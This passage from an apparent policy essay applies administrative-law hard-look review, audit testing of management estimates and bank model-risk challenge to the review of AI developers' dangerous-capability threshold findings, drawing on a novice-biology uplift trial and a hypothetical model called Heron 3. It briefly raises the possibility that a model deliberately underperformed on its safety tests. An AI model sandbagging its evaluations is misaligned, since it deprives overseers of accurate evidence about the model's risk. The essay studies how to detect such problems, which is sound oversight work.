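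The Court went further in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025). A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah's Uinta Basin. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado*, the appeals court found that the board had wrongly limited its study of environmental effects. The Supreme Court reversed 8–0. SCOTUSblog's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County, Colorado* reports the Court's holding that the appeals court had failed to give the board "substantial" deference and that the board didn't have to study the effects of separate projects at either end of the line. Three justices agreed with the result but wrote separately.

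Lawyers disagree about how new this standard is. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) says the Court may have clarified the standard, modified it or invented a new one. Robert Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, notes drily that sweeping deference has suddenly become a "bedrock principle."

*Seven County* is a poor guide to threshold decisions. The Court deferred partly because the National Environmental Policy Act requires agencies to study environmental harm but doesn't forbid them to cause it. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* describes the Act as "purely procedural". By contrast, a safety framework commits the developer to act if a model crosses a threshold. Substantial deference might suit a decision about how many indirect consequences a risk report should trace, but a finding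 that a model needs no extra safeguards deserves a harder look.

### What *Loper Bright* changed

American courts still defer to agencies in some ways, but no longer on what statutes mean. Under *Chevron* (1984), judges had to accept an agency's permissible reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court, in an opinion by Chief Justice John Roberts, overruled *Chevron* and told judges to decide for themselves what statutes mean. Judges may still learn from an agency's reading, particularly if the agency adopted it when the statute was new and has kept to it since.

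*Loper Bright* did not change hard-look review. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Administrative Procedure Act requires deference on policy and findings of fact, though not on law. If a statute gives an agency discretion, judges decide how far it extends and then check that the agency reasoned properly within it, a check for which Roberts cited *State Farm*.

The same division works for AI developers. A reviewer can interpret the framework independently, as *Kisor* also suggests, and then apply the four questions to the developer's prediction about what the model can do.

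### Sending the decision back

When an agency fails hard-look review, the court usually sends the decision back for the agency to reconsider (a remand). It doesn't write a new rule itself. Rehnquist noted in *State Farm* that NHTSA could still cancel the whole requirement if it gave a rational explanation, but the government changed its mind. According to a Justice Department brief from a later case, the new rule required automatic restraints in all new cars after a four-year phase-in starting in September 1986. The SEC, by contrast, had kept to its original result after *Chenery*.

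Heron 3's developer could test the remaining 24 novices, answer Osei and publish the same conclusion in more careful words. That would still be an improvement, because the extra testing might have revealed a 15-point gain.

The court must also decide whether to cancel the agency's decision or leave it in force while the agency reconsiders. Sean Marotta, in *Deference Is King, Downstream Effects Are Dead Post-Seven County*, suggests that *Seven County* may implicitly endorse leaving such decisions in force, an option on which the Supreme Court had never ruled. For an AI model, the equivalent question is whether customers can keep using it while the developer repairs its argument. If the reviewer doesn't address this, the developer will decide, and it will probably keep selling the model.

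### Does hard-look review slow agencies down?

Critics have long argued that officials who expect a lawsuit may spend years preparing answers to every conceivable objection, or give up on a rule altogether. Scholars call this ossification. Jerry Mashaw and David Harfst argued in *The Struggle for Auto Safety* (1990) that this happened to NHTSA, which turned from writing safety rules to recalling defective cars, partly because courts were less likely to interfere with recalls. Kavanaugh made a related complaint in *Seven County*. Bloomberg Law's *Kavanaugh Urges NEPA Course Correction Courts Should Listen* quotes him saying that opponents of new infrastructure use environmental review to stop or delay it.

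The statistical evidence for ossification is weaker than these accounts suggest. In *Testing the Ossification Thesis* (2012), Jason and Susan Yackee examined rules issued by the Department of the Interior between 1950 and 1990 and found little sign of a serious slowdown. But they studied only one department, and a count of finished rules can't include those that officials were afraid to start.

Research suggests that agencies often get most of what they wanted after a court sends a decision back to them, which is called a remand. Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, in *To the Chevron Station* (1990), estimated that challengers won major changes after about 40% of remands. William Jordan, in *Ossification Revisited* (2000), found that agencies eventually achieved their policy goals for about 80% of the rules that the main appeals court for agency cases had remanded between 1985 and 1995. The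 two figures are compatible because an agency can change a rule substantially and still achieve its main aim. Neither study shows how often the second decision was better.

Slow review also has different consequences when the decision is a developer's. Delaying a smog rule leaves people breathing dirtier air, while delaying a model leaves them without a product, which may be a real loss but is usually smaller than the harm a threshold is meant to prevent. The FCC's 17 years are still a warning that a reviewer can block a decision indefinitely by asking for data that nobody has. To avoid this, a reviewer who sends a decision back should say what evidence or explanation would be enough.

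### What developers could copy

The main difficulty with treating a developer like an agency is that the developer writes its own rules. White stressed that Congress had meant safety to be NHTSA's overriding concern, so a court could hold NHTSA to that. But if a reviewer objects that a developer relied on an irrelevant factor, the developer can amend its framework to make the factor relevant next time.

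The Supreme Court held in *State Farm* that an agency abandoning a settled policy must explain itself more fully than if it had declined to act in the first place. A reviewer could ask a developer that raises a threshold or drops a safeguard to explain what it has learned since it wrote the old version. This would not stop a developer from weakening its framework, but it would make it harder to do so quietly.

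Public comment would be easier to imitate. Before an agency finalises a major rule, it normally publishes a draft, invites objections and answers the significant ones. On a smaller scale, developers could send a draft finding to their own scientists and outside evaluators for perhaps ten working days, then answer each serious objection in writing. METR's exchange of drafts with Anthropic already worked somewhat like this.

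The developer would need a rule for which objections it must answer. In *Ohio v. EPA*, the challengers had to have raised their objection with "reasonable specificity", and Gorsuch thought it enough that the EPA had notice of the substance. A developer could fairly ask for more, because its commenters would be a few specialists. It could expect them to identify the claim they dispute, give a reason and say how their objection might change the conclusion, a standard that Osei's one sentence would nearly meet.

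Full public comment probably isn't possible for biological weapons, because the draft might help an attacker. If the developer chooses the commenters instead, it may leave out the person with the best objection, so outside evaluators should be able to add others.

The agency's duty to the public is the hardest thing to copy. A developer could write a framework that tolerates far too much risk, follow it faithfully, answer every objection and still pass all four of White's tests.

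## Testing the estimate, as auditors test management's

A developer can answer every objection and still get the risk estimate wrong. Hard-look review would catch Heron 3's developer ignoring Osei, but it can't determine whether the model has a 3% or a 14% chance of crossing the threshold. Auditors have to judge similar numbers every year, because large companies' accounts contain many estimates made by management.

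A bank must report in December what its loans are worth without knowing which borrowers will default next year, so it sets aside an allowance for the losses it expects. Other companies estimate warranty claims, the cost of a lawsuit, or the value of a factory that nobody has offered to buy. Two honest managers with the same files could arrive at different figures. A manager who needs to hit a profit target can also choose a low figure for expected losses, since a smaller allowance means a larger profit.

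In the United States, auditors test such figures under the PCAOB's *AS 2501*, adopted in 2018. Many other countries use an international standard from the same year, ISA 540 (Revised), sometimes under a local name. The AASC's *Philippine Standard on Auditing 540 (Revised)*, for example, reproduces it in full. Both the US and international standards let auditors use one or more of the same three approaches: test how management made the estimate, develop an independent one, or look at what happened afterwards.

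### Testing a bank's loan losses

Suppose a bank has lent 400 million to small businesses. Management expects 3.5% of the loans to default and the bank to lose half the money on those, so it records an allowance of 7 million.

The auditor tests management's process by examining its method, data and assumptions. The auditor might check a sample of loan files against the bank's records and redo the arithmetic. Finding the assumptions that most affect the estimate is harder. The default rate is one, because each half-point change in it raises or lowers the estimate by 1 million. In this example, the auditor discovers that management took the rate from the past five years, which included no recession.

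The bank's assumption that it will recover half the money depends partly on its own future conduct, such as seizing and selling property promptly. For such assumptions, the PCAOB tells auditors to consider the company's written plans, whether it has carried out its stated intentions before, and whether it has the means to act.

The auditor could also develop an independent expectation. Using a longer history that includes a recession, the auditor finds evidence for default rates between 4% and 6%, which gives a range of 8 to 12 million. The auditor may use management's figure for recoveries but must test it first.

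The remaining approach is to check the estimate against later events. Auditors usually finish their work some weeks after the year ends, so they may learn in February that a large borrower has gone bankrupt. The bankruptcy is good evidence that the allowance was too low if the borrower was already failing in December, but it is little evidence of the loan's value in December if a fire destroyed the borrower's only warehouse in January.

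Management's estimate of 7 million is below the auditor's range of 8 to 12 million. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2810*, the auditor treats the difference between management's estimate and the closest reasonable estimate as a misstatement, which here is 1 million. The true shortfall is at least that much and could be as much as 5 million, because the right figure could be anywhere in the range. If management had recorded 8 million, there would ordinarily be no misstatement, even if the auditor thought the evidence best supported 10 million.

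This is a numerical form of reasonableness review. The auditor defers to management inside the range and overrules it outside, so the width of the range matters. An auditor who stretched it to 7 to 13 million would no longer find a misstatement. To prevent this, both standards allow a range to include only reasonable amounts that the evidence supports. An auditor who knows very little is not supposed to set a very wide range and approve whatever falls within it.

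### Estimates that all lean one way

Suppose the bank raises its allowance to 8 million, and the auditor turns to three other estimates. All amounts are in millions.

| Estimate | Auditor's range | Best supported | Recorded | Effect on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan losses | 8–12 | 10 | 8 | +2.0 |
| Lawsuits | 1–3 | 2 | 1.2 | +0.8 |
| Refunds owed to customers | 3–5 | 4 | 3.4 | +0.6 |
| Value of seized property | 20–26 | 23 | 25 | +2.0 |

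Each of the four recorded figures is inside its range, so none is a misstatement. But together they make the bank's profit 5.4 million higher than the best-supported figures would. If materiality, the auditors' term for the smallest error that would matter to investors, is 2.5 million, the combined difference is more than twice that amount.

The PCAOB requires auditors to consider whether a pattern like this indicates bias. It could still be luck. If each estimate were independently and equally likely to raise or lower profit, all four would raise it one time in sixteen. The auditor would therefore want more evidence, such as where the same estimates fell last year. If they were all at the cautious end then and are all at the optimistic end now, management may be saving profit in good years to use in bad ones.

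Auditors also compare last year's estimates with what happened. If the bank set aside 6 million and lost 9 million, that alone shows little, because even a careful estimate can be wrong. But if its losses exceed its allowance four years in a row, its method is probably biased. Under ISA 540 (Revised), auditors use this comparison to judge this year's risk of error, not to discredit an old estimate that was appropriate given the information available then.

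A reviewer of an AI developer could look for the same patterns. METR graded the flaws in Anthropic's staff survey one at a time, but the miscounted answer, the one-sided follow-ups and probably the wording all favoured a reassuring result. An auditor would treat that pattern itself as a warning sign. It wouldn't prove that anyone meant to mislead, because one team's honest optimism could explain all three flaws.

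Past estimates are harder to check, because a threshold judgment about biological weapons may never have an observable outcome. A reviewer can, however, ask the developer to retest last year's model with this year's better methods. If older models repeatedly prove more capable than the developer said, the reviewer should expect that the developer has underestimated the new model too.

### How much does a model help a novice?

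*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public experiment on how much models help novices with dangerous biology. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks in a laboratory to work alone on harmless tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus versions of the leading models without the usual safety filters, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

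The main result was that five of the 76 people with only the internet completed the three central tasks (6.6%), as did four of the 77 with models (5.2%). People with models did slightly better on four of the five individual tasks. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with models and 55% without, though this difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance.

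Because so few people had finished, Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all the tasks in a statistical model they had not planned in advance. They estimated that having a language model multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. So language models may have more than doubled people's chances of success, or somewhat reduced them.

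Suppose a developer defines a threshold as doubling a novice's chance of success, and cites this trial to argue that its new model is below that threshold. A reviewer could test the claim using the auditor's three approaches.

**The developer's process.** The trial gives the developer more than one figure to choose from, including a ratio of 0.79 for the main result, which makes the models look useless, and a pooled estimate of 1.42 for a typical task. AS 2501 requires auditors to find out why a company chose its method when others give significantly different answers. Either choice is defensible here. The researchers committed to the main analysis beforehand, so nobody could have picked it for its answer, but its result rests on nine successes. The pooled estimate uses far more of the data, but the researchers chose the statistical model behind it after seeing how few people had succeeded.

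The reviewer should also ask about changes to the test. The researchers lowered the pass mark for producing the virus after the study had ended, but before anyone analysing the results knew which participants had used models. They therefore couldn't have chosen the new mark to favour either group.

The developer's assumptions are easier to challenge. It assumes that its own users would be no better at getting help than the participants were. The participants had four hours of training with language models, and 40% of them never uploaded an image for a model to look at. The developer also assumes that a model from late 2026 helps no more than one from mid-2025, which is hard to believe. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. But the trial also makes the laboratory work look easier than it would be for an attacker, because the participants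 didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and their cloning task was simpler than the real one.

If the developer also relies on safeguards, it is assuming something about its own conduct, for example that it will filter dangerous requests as promised. An auditor would ask whether the developer had kept such promises before. In Anthropic's case, filters were missing from its contractor platforms for almost a year before the company noticed.

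**An independent expectation.** The reviewer could run another trial with the new model, but a conclusive one would be expensive. If 6.6% of people succeed without a model and a model doubles that rate, a trial needs roughly 630 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is about four times as many as the 2025 trial had.

A cheaper option is to measure how far people get. Hong and colleagues divided the tasks into 22 steps, and at 21 of them a larger share of the group with models completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent results would be, because somebody who is ahead at one step will usually be ahead at the next. Still, counting partial progress provides data on the large majority who never finish. By early October 2026 nobody appeared to have published a comparable laboratory trial of that year's models,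 so a reviewer of a new model would have to adjust the 2025 figures or find other evidence.

The reviewer might instead ask experts for a forecast, but experts overestimated the success rates in this trial, both with and without models. Before the trial, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of people would succeed with only the internet and 27% with models. The ratio of those predictions, 2.25, may not have been too high, since it lies within the trial's interval. These results give the reviewer reason to distrust the experts' sense of how hard the work is, but don't yet show whether the experts overestimated how much the models help.

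Later events give a reviewer the least to work with, because there are none before a release. After a release, months without a known attack are some evidence of low risk, and METR gave weight to Claude Opus 4.6's uneventful record in public use. But very few people try to build biological weapons, and safeguards may have stopped those who asked for help. One would expect an uneventful year whether the model multiplied a novice's chances of success by 1.2 or by 2.5. Ordinary use might reveal more. If untrained students began completing difficult laboratory work with the model's help, the reviewer would have reason to revisit the estimate, after checking that the model hadn't gained new tools since its release.

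### When the range straddles the threshold

The interval from 0.74 to 2.62 contains the developer's threshold of 2. If a reviewer used it as an auditor's range, almost any claim would pass, whether the developer said that its model multiplies success by 0.9 or by 2.5. The interval is wide because the trial was small, whereas an auditor's range is supposed to contain only answers that the evidence supports.

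It is more useful to ask how likely the model is to be over the threshold. The interval is enough for an approximate answer. If uncertainty about the logarithm of the ratio follows a normal distribution, the centre is about 0.331 and the standard deviation 0.323. The chance that the true ratio exceeds a threshold $t$ is then

$$P(\text{ratio} > t) = 1 - \Phi\left(\frac{\ln t - 0.331}{0.323}\right),$$

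where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below a value. As a check, the formula gives an 85% chance that the models helped at all, close to the 85.5% that Hong and colleagues report.

The table applies it to four possible thresholds. The last column assumes that a newer model multiplies a novice's chances by 1.5 times as much as the 2025 models did. The 1.5 figure is invented.

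| Threshold: success multiplied by | Chance that the 2025 models exceed it | Chance for the newer model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 41% | 85% |
| 2 | 13% | 55% |
| 2.5 | 3% | 29% |
| 3 | 1% | 13% |

If a missed danger is 20 times as bad as a needless delay, as assumed earlier, precautions make sense when the chance of danger is above about 4.8%. On this evidence alone, the 2025 models need precautions if the threshold is 2 but not if it is 2.5. The newer model needs them at every threshold in the table.

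Although the range includes values above and below the threshold, the reviewer can conclude from the trial that the 2025 models probably didn't triple a novice's success on a typical task. The trial doesn't show that they less than doubled it, and it shows even less about a model released a year later. A developer that claims to be below a threshold of 2 needs other evidence, such as failed attempts by skilled testers to get a working protocol out of the model.

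The reviewer should also be suspicious of a framework that commits the developer to safeguards for "substantial" help without defining "substantial" with a number. The developer can then choose the definition after seeing the result, and in the table that choice can change the chance for the 2025 models from 41% to 1%.

When a company hasn't dealt properly with the uncertainty in an estimate, auditors following ISA 540 (Revised) ask management to do more work, reconsider its figure or disclose more about the uncertainty. If the response is inadequate, the auditors develop their own figure or range as far as is practicable. For a developer, more work might mean extending the trial or testing the newer model on the tasks where the older ones failed. In the 2025 trial, models often gave people wrong genetic sequences for the cloning task, so a reviewer would particularly want to know whether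 the new model still makes those mistakes.

### What auditors do in practice

Auditors often fall short of these standards. Emily Griffith, Jacqueline Hammersley and Kathryn Kadous interviewed experienced auditors for *Audits of Complex Estimates as Verification of Management Numbers* (2015). They found that auditors tended to verify management's figure part by part, and that few developed their own estimate. An auditor who works this way can match every input to a document and still not notice that the total makes no sense given what else is happening to the company.

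The PCAOB staff's *Audit Focus* warns of a similar risk, that auditors may anchor on management's estimate and give too much weight to evidence that confirms it. A reviewer who reads "very low" on the first page of a risk report faces the same risk. One remedy is for the reviewer to write down an estimate from the raw test results before reading the developer's conclusion. This takes very little effort, and the reviewer can use the difference between the two estimates to decide where to look.

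An estimate may be too uncertain for even a faultless audit to provide the precision that readers probably expect from a clean report. *Extreme Estimation Uncertainty in Fair Value Estimates*, by Brant Christensen, Steven Glover and David Wood (2012), showed that the range of reasonable values for some companies' estimates was many times larger than materiality. The invented bank has a mild version of this problem, since its range for loan losses is 4 million wide and an error of 2.5 million would matter to investors. The interval in the biology trial is likewise far too wide to settle whether a model doubles a novice's chances.

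Inspections suggest that estimates remain difficult to audit. The International Forum of Independent Audit Regulators (IFIAR) surveys its members on their inspections of the six largest audit networks. In 2025 the members inspected 836 audits of listed companies and found at least one fault in 292, or 35%, according to Thomson Reuters' *Global audit regulators report slight rise in inspection findings in 2025 survey*. Estimates were among the areas where faults were most frequent. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that the overall rate fell from 47% in 2014 to 26% in 2022, then began to rise again.

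The figures for estimates alone are a little more encouraging. IOSCO (2026), the international body of securities regulators, reports findings in roughly 16–22% of audits inspected in the five years to 2025, an improvement on the previous five years. A finding means the auditor did too little work, and the company's accounts may still be right. But CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB’s Latest ‘Audit Focus’ Explores Challenges of Auditing Accounting Estimates* (2025) reports that American inspectors still find basic faults, such as auditors failing to identify which assumptions mattered.

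The international standard-setter is now reviewing how well ISA 540 (Revised) works. According to FAOA's *IFIAR issues a statement*, IFIAR told the standard-setter in June 2026 that the standard had clarified several things but that auditors still had significant trouble applying it. AI reviewers should probably expect more trouble, at least at first. Auditors have detailed standards, decades of practice and inspectors who check their files, yet about a third of the inspected audits still had a fault.

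### A framework for judging judgments

Companies and their auditors complain that regulators second-guess reasonable judgments. An SEC advisory committee on financial reporting, chaired by the fund manager Robert Pozen, took this up in 2008. It heard that the fear of second-guessing led people to ask for ever more detailed rules so that they wouldn't have to exercise judgment. In an interim report that February, it proposed a framework for deciding whether a professional judgment was reasonable.

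Under the proposal, a regulator would look at how a company had reached a judgment before rejecting it. The regulator would check whether the company had gathered the facts reasonably available at the time, considered the alternatives, used reliable data and assumptions, spent enough time on the question, and recorded its reasons. Some supporters also wanted a safe harbour, meaning that regulators would leave a judgment alone if the company had followed these steps.

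Investor advocates objected that a safe harbour would protect bad accounting if it was well documented. Others expected the steps to become a checklist that people would fill in after choosing their answer. The committee's final report, in August 2008, made a milder proposal, recommending that the SEC publish a statement explaining how it evaluates judgments and which factors it considers, and that the PCAOB do something similar for auditors. Lehman Brothers collapsed about six weeks later, and the SEC apparently never issued the statement.

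The milder version would suit AI developers better than the safe harbour. A developer that knows what a reviewer will ask can collect the evidence while that is still easy, for instance by keeping all 60 novices in Heron 3's trial. But the committee's factors mostly concern how carefully the developer worked, and a careful team can still produce an estimate that is far too low. A reviewer who publishes such a list should keep the right to test the estimate itself, and to reject it even if the developer has completed every step.

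## Challenging the model, as banks and their supervisors do

An auditor tests management's estimates once a year, but a large bank also employs people to look for faults in its estimates year-round. Most of these estimates come from models, which in banking means statistical formulas, not AI systems. One model might predict which borrowers will default, and another how much the traders could lose by tomorrow. An error in either model affects every decision that relies on it.

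An AI developer's closest equivalent to such a model is its method for deciding how dangerous an AI system is. The method might combine a laboratory trial, a question set and a staff survey with assumptions about what the results imply for real attackers. The lessons from banking apply to this method more than to the AI system itself.

### Incentives, competence and influence

In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued guidance that bankers call SR 11-7. The guidance centred on effective challenge, the critical analysis of a model by informed, objective people who have the power to get it changed. According to the law firm Orrick's commentary *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), the regulators thought effective challenge depended on "incentives, competence, and influence".

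Challengers need good incentives, competence and influence, and a challenger who lacks any one of these can do thorough work without changing anything. Their incentives are poor if they built the model or lose their bonus when it launches late, so the regulators wanted them separate from the model's developers and paid in a way that supported honest criticism. Competence means enough technical skill to find the errors. Influence comes from explicit authority, seniority and the support of top management.

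JPMorgan Chase had a team to challenge its models, but the team approved a flawed one within a year of the guidance. In January 2012, one of the bank's offices, which held huge bets on whether companies would default, pushed the bank over its limit on value at risk (VaR). VaR estimates how much a bank could lose on all but its worst days. At the end of the month, the office switched to a new VaR model that roughly halved its reported risk, a U.S. Senate subcommittee found in 2013.

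JPMorgan's own inquiry found that the new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff pasted data by hand. One formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made markets look about half as volatile as they were. The bank's reviewers had noticed operational problems, but the office was pressing them to finish, and they approved the model on a promise that someone would fix the problems. The bank returned to the old model in May, and the bets eventually lost at least $6.2 billion. The spreadsheets hid how much risk the office was taking, though they didn't cause the losses.

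A reviewer should closely examine any change of method made just as the old method starts producing unwelcome results. Anthropic had a respectable reason for relying on a staff survey once its tests of autonomous work had saturated, but the timing alone would have justified extra scrutiny.

### The guidance that replaced SR 11-7

American regulators withdrew SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge but describes it differently. Challengers now need expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. The regulators still mention conflicts of interest but no longer discuss pay in detail. They write that the quality of a validation depends on its rigour, not on the bank's organisational structure. That is true of a finished review, but JPMorgan's case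 suggests that structure affects how rigorous a review is likely to be.

The regulators expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The old figure was $1 billion, according to Orrick. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the accompanying bulletin, confirms that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank for departing from it. They can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

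The regulators had some reason to retreat. Davis Polk, another law firm, reports that examiners had long treated the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7, as if it had the force of law. The American Banker opinion piece *regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* points out that Congress's audit office had concluded that the guidance was legally a rule. But effective challenge requires influence, and bank staff who challenge a model have less influence if they can no longer warn their managers that an examiner will object.

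The new guidance also excludes generative AI, which produces text and other content, and agentic AI, which acts with little supervision, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". On 4 November 2026 the OCC partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* describes it as a resource that creates no new requirements for banks. The framework repeats the idea of effective challenge. According to PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026), the OCC does not count merely clicking "approve" as real oversight, and the person overseeing the AI needs the skills, the facts and the power to reject what it is doing.

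The exclusion is understandable. *Supervising what you cannot inspect* (Juneja and Sane, 2026) contrasts AI with a bank's traditional scorecard, a short list of weighted factors that a supervisor could read and trace to documents. The Systemic Risk Centre (2025) notes that standard validation techniques don't work on AI models, and that people monitor the models' performance with evaluations instead. But a developer's reasons for thinking that a model is safe are much more like the scorecard. Anyone with the file can read the design of Heron 3's novice trial and ask why the developer averaged its experts' estimates as it did.

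### Getting permission to use a model

Bank supervisors do more than encourage internal criticism. For some purposes a bank can't use its own model until a supervisor approves it.

The most important of these purposes is setting capital, the part of a bank's funding that comes from shareholders and absorbs losses. The riskier a bank's loans, the more capital it needs. Regulators measure this risk with risk-weighted assets, in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one of the same size. A bank can use standard weights set by regulators or, with permission, calculate its own. To get permission, it has to supply years of data and an independent validation, and pass the "use test" by showing that it relies on much the same estimates when it decides whom to lend to and at what price.

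The supervisor can refuse approval, attach conditions to it or withdraw it later. A bank without approval uses the standard weights, so it can keep lending, but usually has to hold more capital.

For models of trading losses, supervisors also have a simple test against reality. Suppose a bank sets its daily VaR at €10 million with 99% confidence. If the model is right, the bank should lose more than €10 million on about one trading day in a hundred, or two or three times in a year of 250 trading days. The Basel Committee, which writes international banking standards, calls each such day an exception. In 1996 it published a "traffic-light" test based on the number of exceptions in a year:

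- **Green (up to four):** the supervisor normally takes no action.
- **Yellow (five to nine):** the bank needs more capital, unless it can explain the exceptions. Under the original rules, it multiplied its VaR by 3.4 to 3.85 instead of the usual 3.
- **Red (ten or more):** the supervisor presumes that the model is wrong, and the multiplier rises to 4.

The test makes mistakes, and the binomial distribution shows how often. If a bank exceeds its VaR on any given day with probability $p$, independently of other days, the chance of a green result is

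$$P(X \le 4) = \sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k} p^k (1-p)^{250-k}.$$

For a sound model, $p$ is 0.01. If a model's true coverage is 98%, $p$ is 0.02, so the bank has twice as many bad days as it claims.

| True coverage | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (sound) | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |

A sound model gets a yellow or red result about 11% of the time, while a model that produces twice as many exceptions as it should still gets a green result about 44% of the time. If supervisors lowered the cut-off, they would catch more bad models but also penalise more good ones. Yellow is a sensible compromise because the bank must explain its results when the evidence is ambiguous. Models are also harder to judge in real markets than the table implies, since bad days tend to cluster.

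### Did approved models understate risk?

*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (2022), by Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig, checks German banks' credit models against later defaults. The banks had adopted approved models at different times, so the researchers could compare loans made under the models with loans made under the standard approach. The default rates that banks reported to regulators as estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the models had lower risk weights but defaulted more often.

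The banks also charged higher interest on those loans, which suggests they knew the loans were riskier than their regulatory models implied. The use test was supposed to prevent this discrepancy.

Two American studies link banks' understatement of risk to motive. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (2017), by Taylor Begley, Amiyatosh Purnanandam and Kuncheng Zheng, found that when a bank's capital fell, its trading losses exceeded its reported VaR more often in the next quarter. *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models* (2018), by Matthew Plosser and João Santos, compared banks' risk estimates for loans they had made jointly, and found that banks with less capital reported lower risk for the same borrower. Honest disagreement alone would not explain why the estimates were lower at the banks that most needed them to be low.

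The European Central Bank (ECB) carried out 200 on-site investigations at 65 banks between 2016 and 2021 as part of its targeted review of internal models. It made more than 5,000 findings and raised risk-weighted assets by about €275 billion, or roughly 12% for the models it examined. Some findings concerned weak documentation or thin data, so they don't all imply that a bank had deliberately understated its risk. The ECB let banks keep using internal models once they had fixed the problems. But supervisors had already approved these models, so approval did not guarantee that a model was sound.

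The Basel Committee responded to doubts about banks' models partly with an output floor, which it agreed in 2017. Under the floor, a bank's risk-weighted assets can't fall below 72.5% of what the standard approach would give. If the standard approach gives €100 billion and the bank's models give €60 billion, the bank must use €72.5 billion. At a capital requirement of 10%, it needs €7.25 billion of capital instead of €6 billion.

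The floor limits how much a bank can gain from an optimistic model, even if nobody finds the error. But a bank with safe loans may hit the floor too. Its required capital then no longer depends on its own estimates, so it has less reason to improve them.

An AI regulator could set minimum safeguards. For example, any AI system that beats the expert average on a set of laboratory questions might need filters against requests for help with biological weapons, whatever its developer concluded about the threshold. Heron 3 scored 71% against the experts' 64%, so it would need the filters. More expensive protections, such as limiting access to vetted customers, would still depend on the developer's own finding. The regulator would have to update the questions regularly, because once every new system beats the experts, the test would no longer distinguish harmless systems from dangerous ones.

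### Who could challenge a threshold finding

R. Osei, who worked at Heron 3's developer, had the competence to see that the novice trial was too small, but no power to make anyone answer. Someone in Osei's position could challenge the finding effectively if the head of safety had to reply in writing before release and a board committee had to settle any remaining disagreement. Even without a veto, the power to delay the decision until someone answered would have been enough to prevent the developer's mistake.

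A challenger should also look for assumptions that several tests share. All three tests of Heron 3, for example, relied on the assumption that the model had not deliberately underperformed. The 2026 banking guidance likewise recommends assessing models both individually and together, because a shared assumption can make several models fail at once.

AI companies promise little of this in their published safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks against practices from industries such as banking and nuclear power. Seven scored 10% or less for having people who can push back on management's decisions, and none scored more than 50%. The scores measure written commitments, so some companies may do better in practice.

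OpenAI was among the companies that scored 50%, because of its Safety Advisory Group. But management can act without the group, so the group's influence depends on management's willingness to listen. The board's safety committee has more power because it can reverse a decision, but its members will rarely know the tests as well as the people who ran them. An effective arrangement would probably let the advisory group take an unresolved objection directly to the board committee.

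Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer is the obvious candidate for an effective challenger, but the job looks closer to making decisions, because the officer normally approves risk reports together with the chief executive. In a bank, the person who approves a model shouldn't also be its main critic. Stelling and colleagues gave Anthropic 75% for having a dedicated risk executive, the highest score, but couldn't tell whether the officer makes decisions or challenges them. Anthropic's staff can criticise a draft report, but they would need protected time and a right to a reply to qualify as effective challengers.

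### Internal audit

An internal auditor has a different job from a challenger. Under the 2026 banking guidance, internal auditors check whether the people who validate models are rigorous and whether the bank follows its own policies, but they generally don't validate models themselves. At Heron 3's developer, an internal auditor would notice that nobody had answered Osei, but wouldn't repeat the novice trial.

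In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) stress that internal auditors report directly to the board and are supposed to have unrestricted access to information. They describe audits at three levels. Auditors could check whether tests of dangerous capabilities reflect how an AI system behaves, whether access controls and monitoring work in daily use, and whether committees and release decisions follow the rules.

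Checking the tests gives the most direct evidence about the danger, but it is the most expensive kind of audit and goes out of date fastest, since new jailbreaks and prompting methods appear constantly. Gomez and colleagues put the interval between major releases at roughly 110 days, so an annual audit could miss two or three of them. Checks on governance stay valid longer. An auditor who establishes in March that unresolved dissent goes to the board can probably still rely on that in September, unless the company reorganises.

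Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the twelve companies they assessed a score of zero for internal audit. One reason may be that few people understand both auditing and frontier AI. Gomez and colleagues suggest employing a chief audit executive and bringing in outside specialists. This arrangement also lets the company restrict its most sensitive material to permanent staff. But the auditor is still an employee, and a board that doesn't want bad news can ignore the auditor's findings. Like outsiders embedded at a developer, internal auditors see a great deal but can't compel the company to act.

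### What an approving supervisor would need

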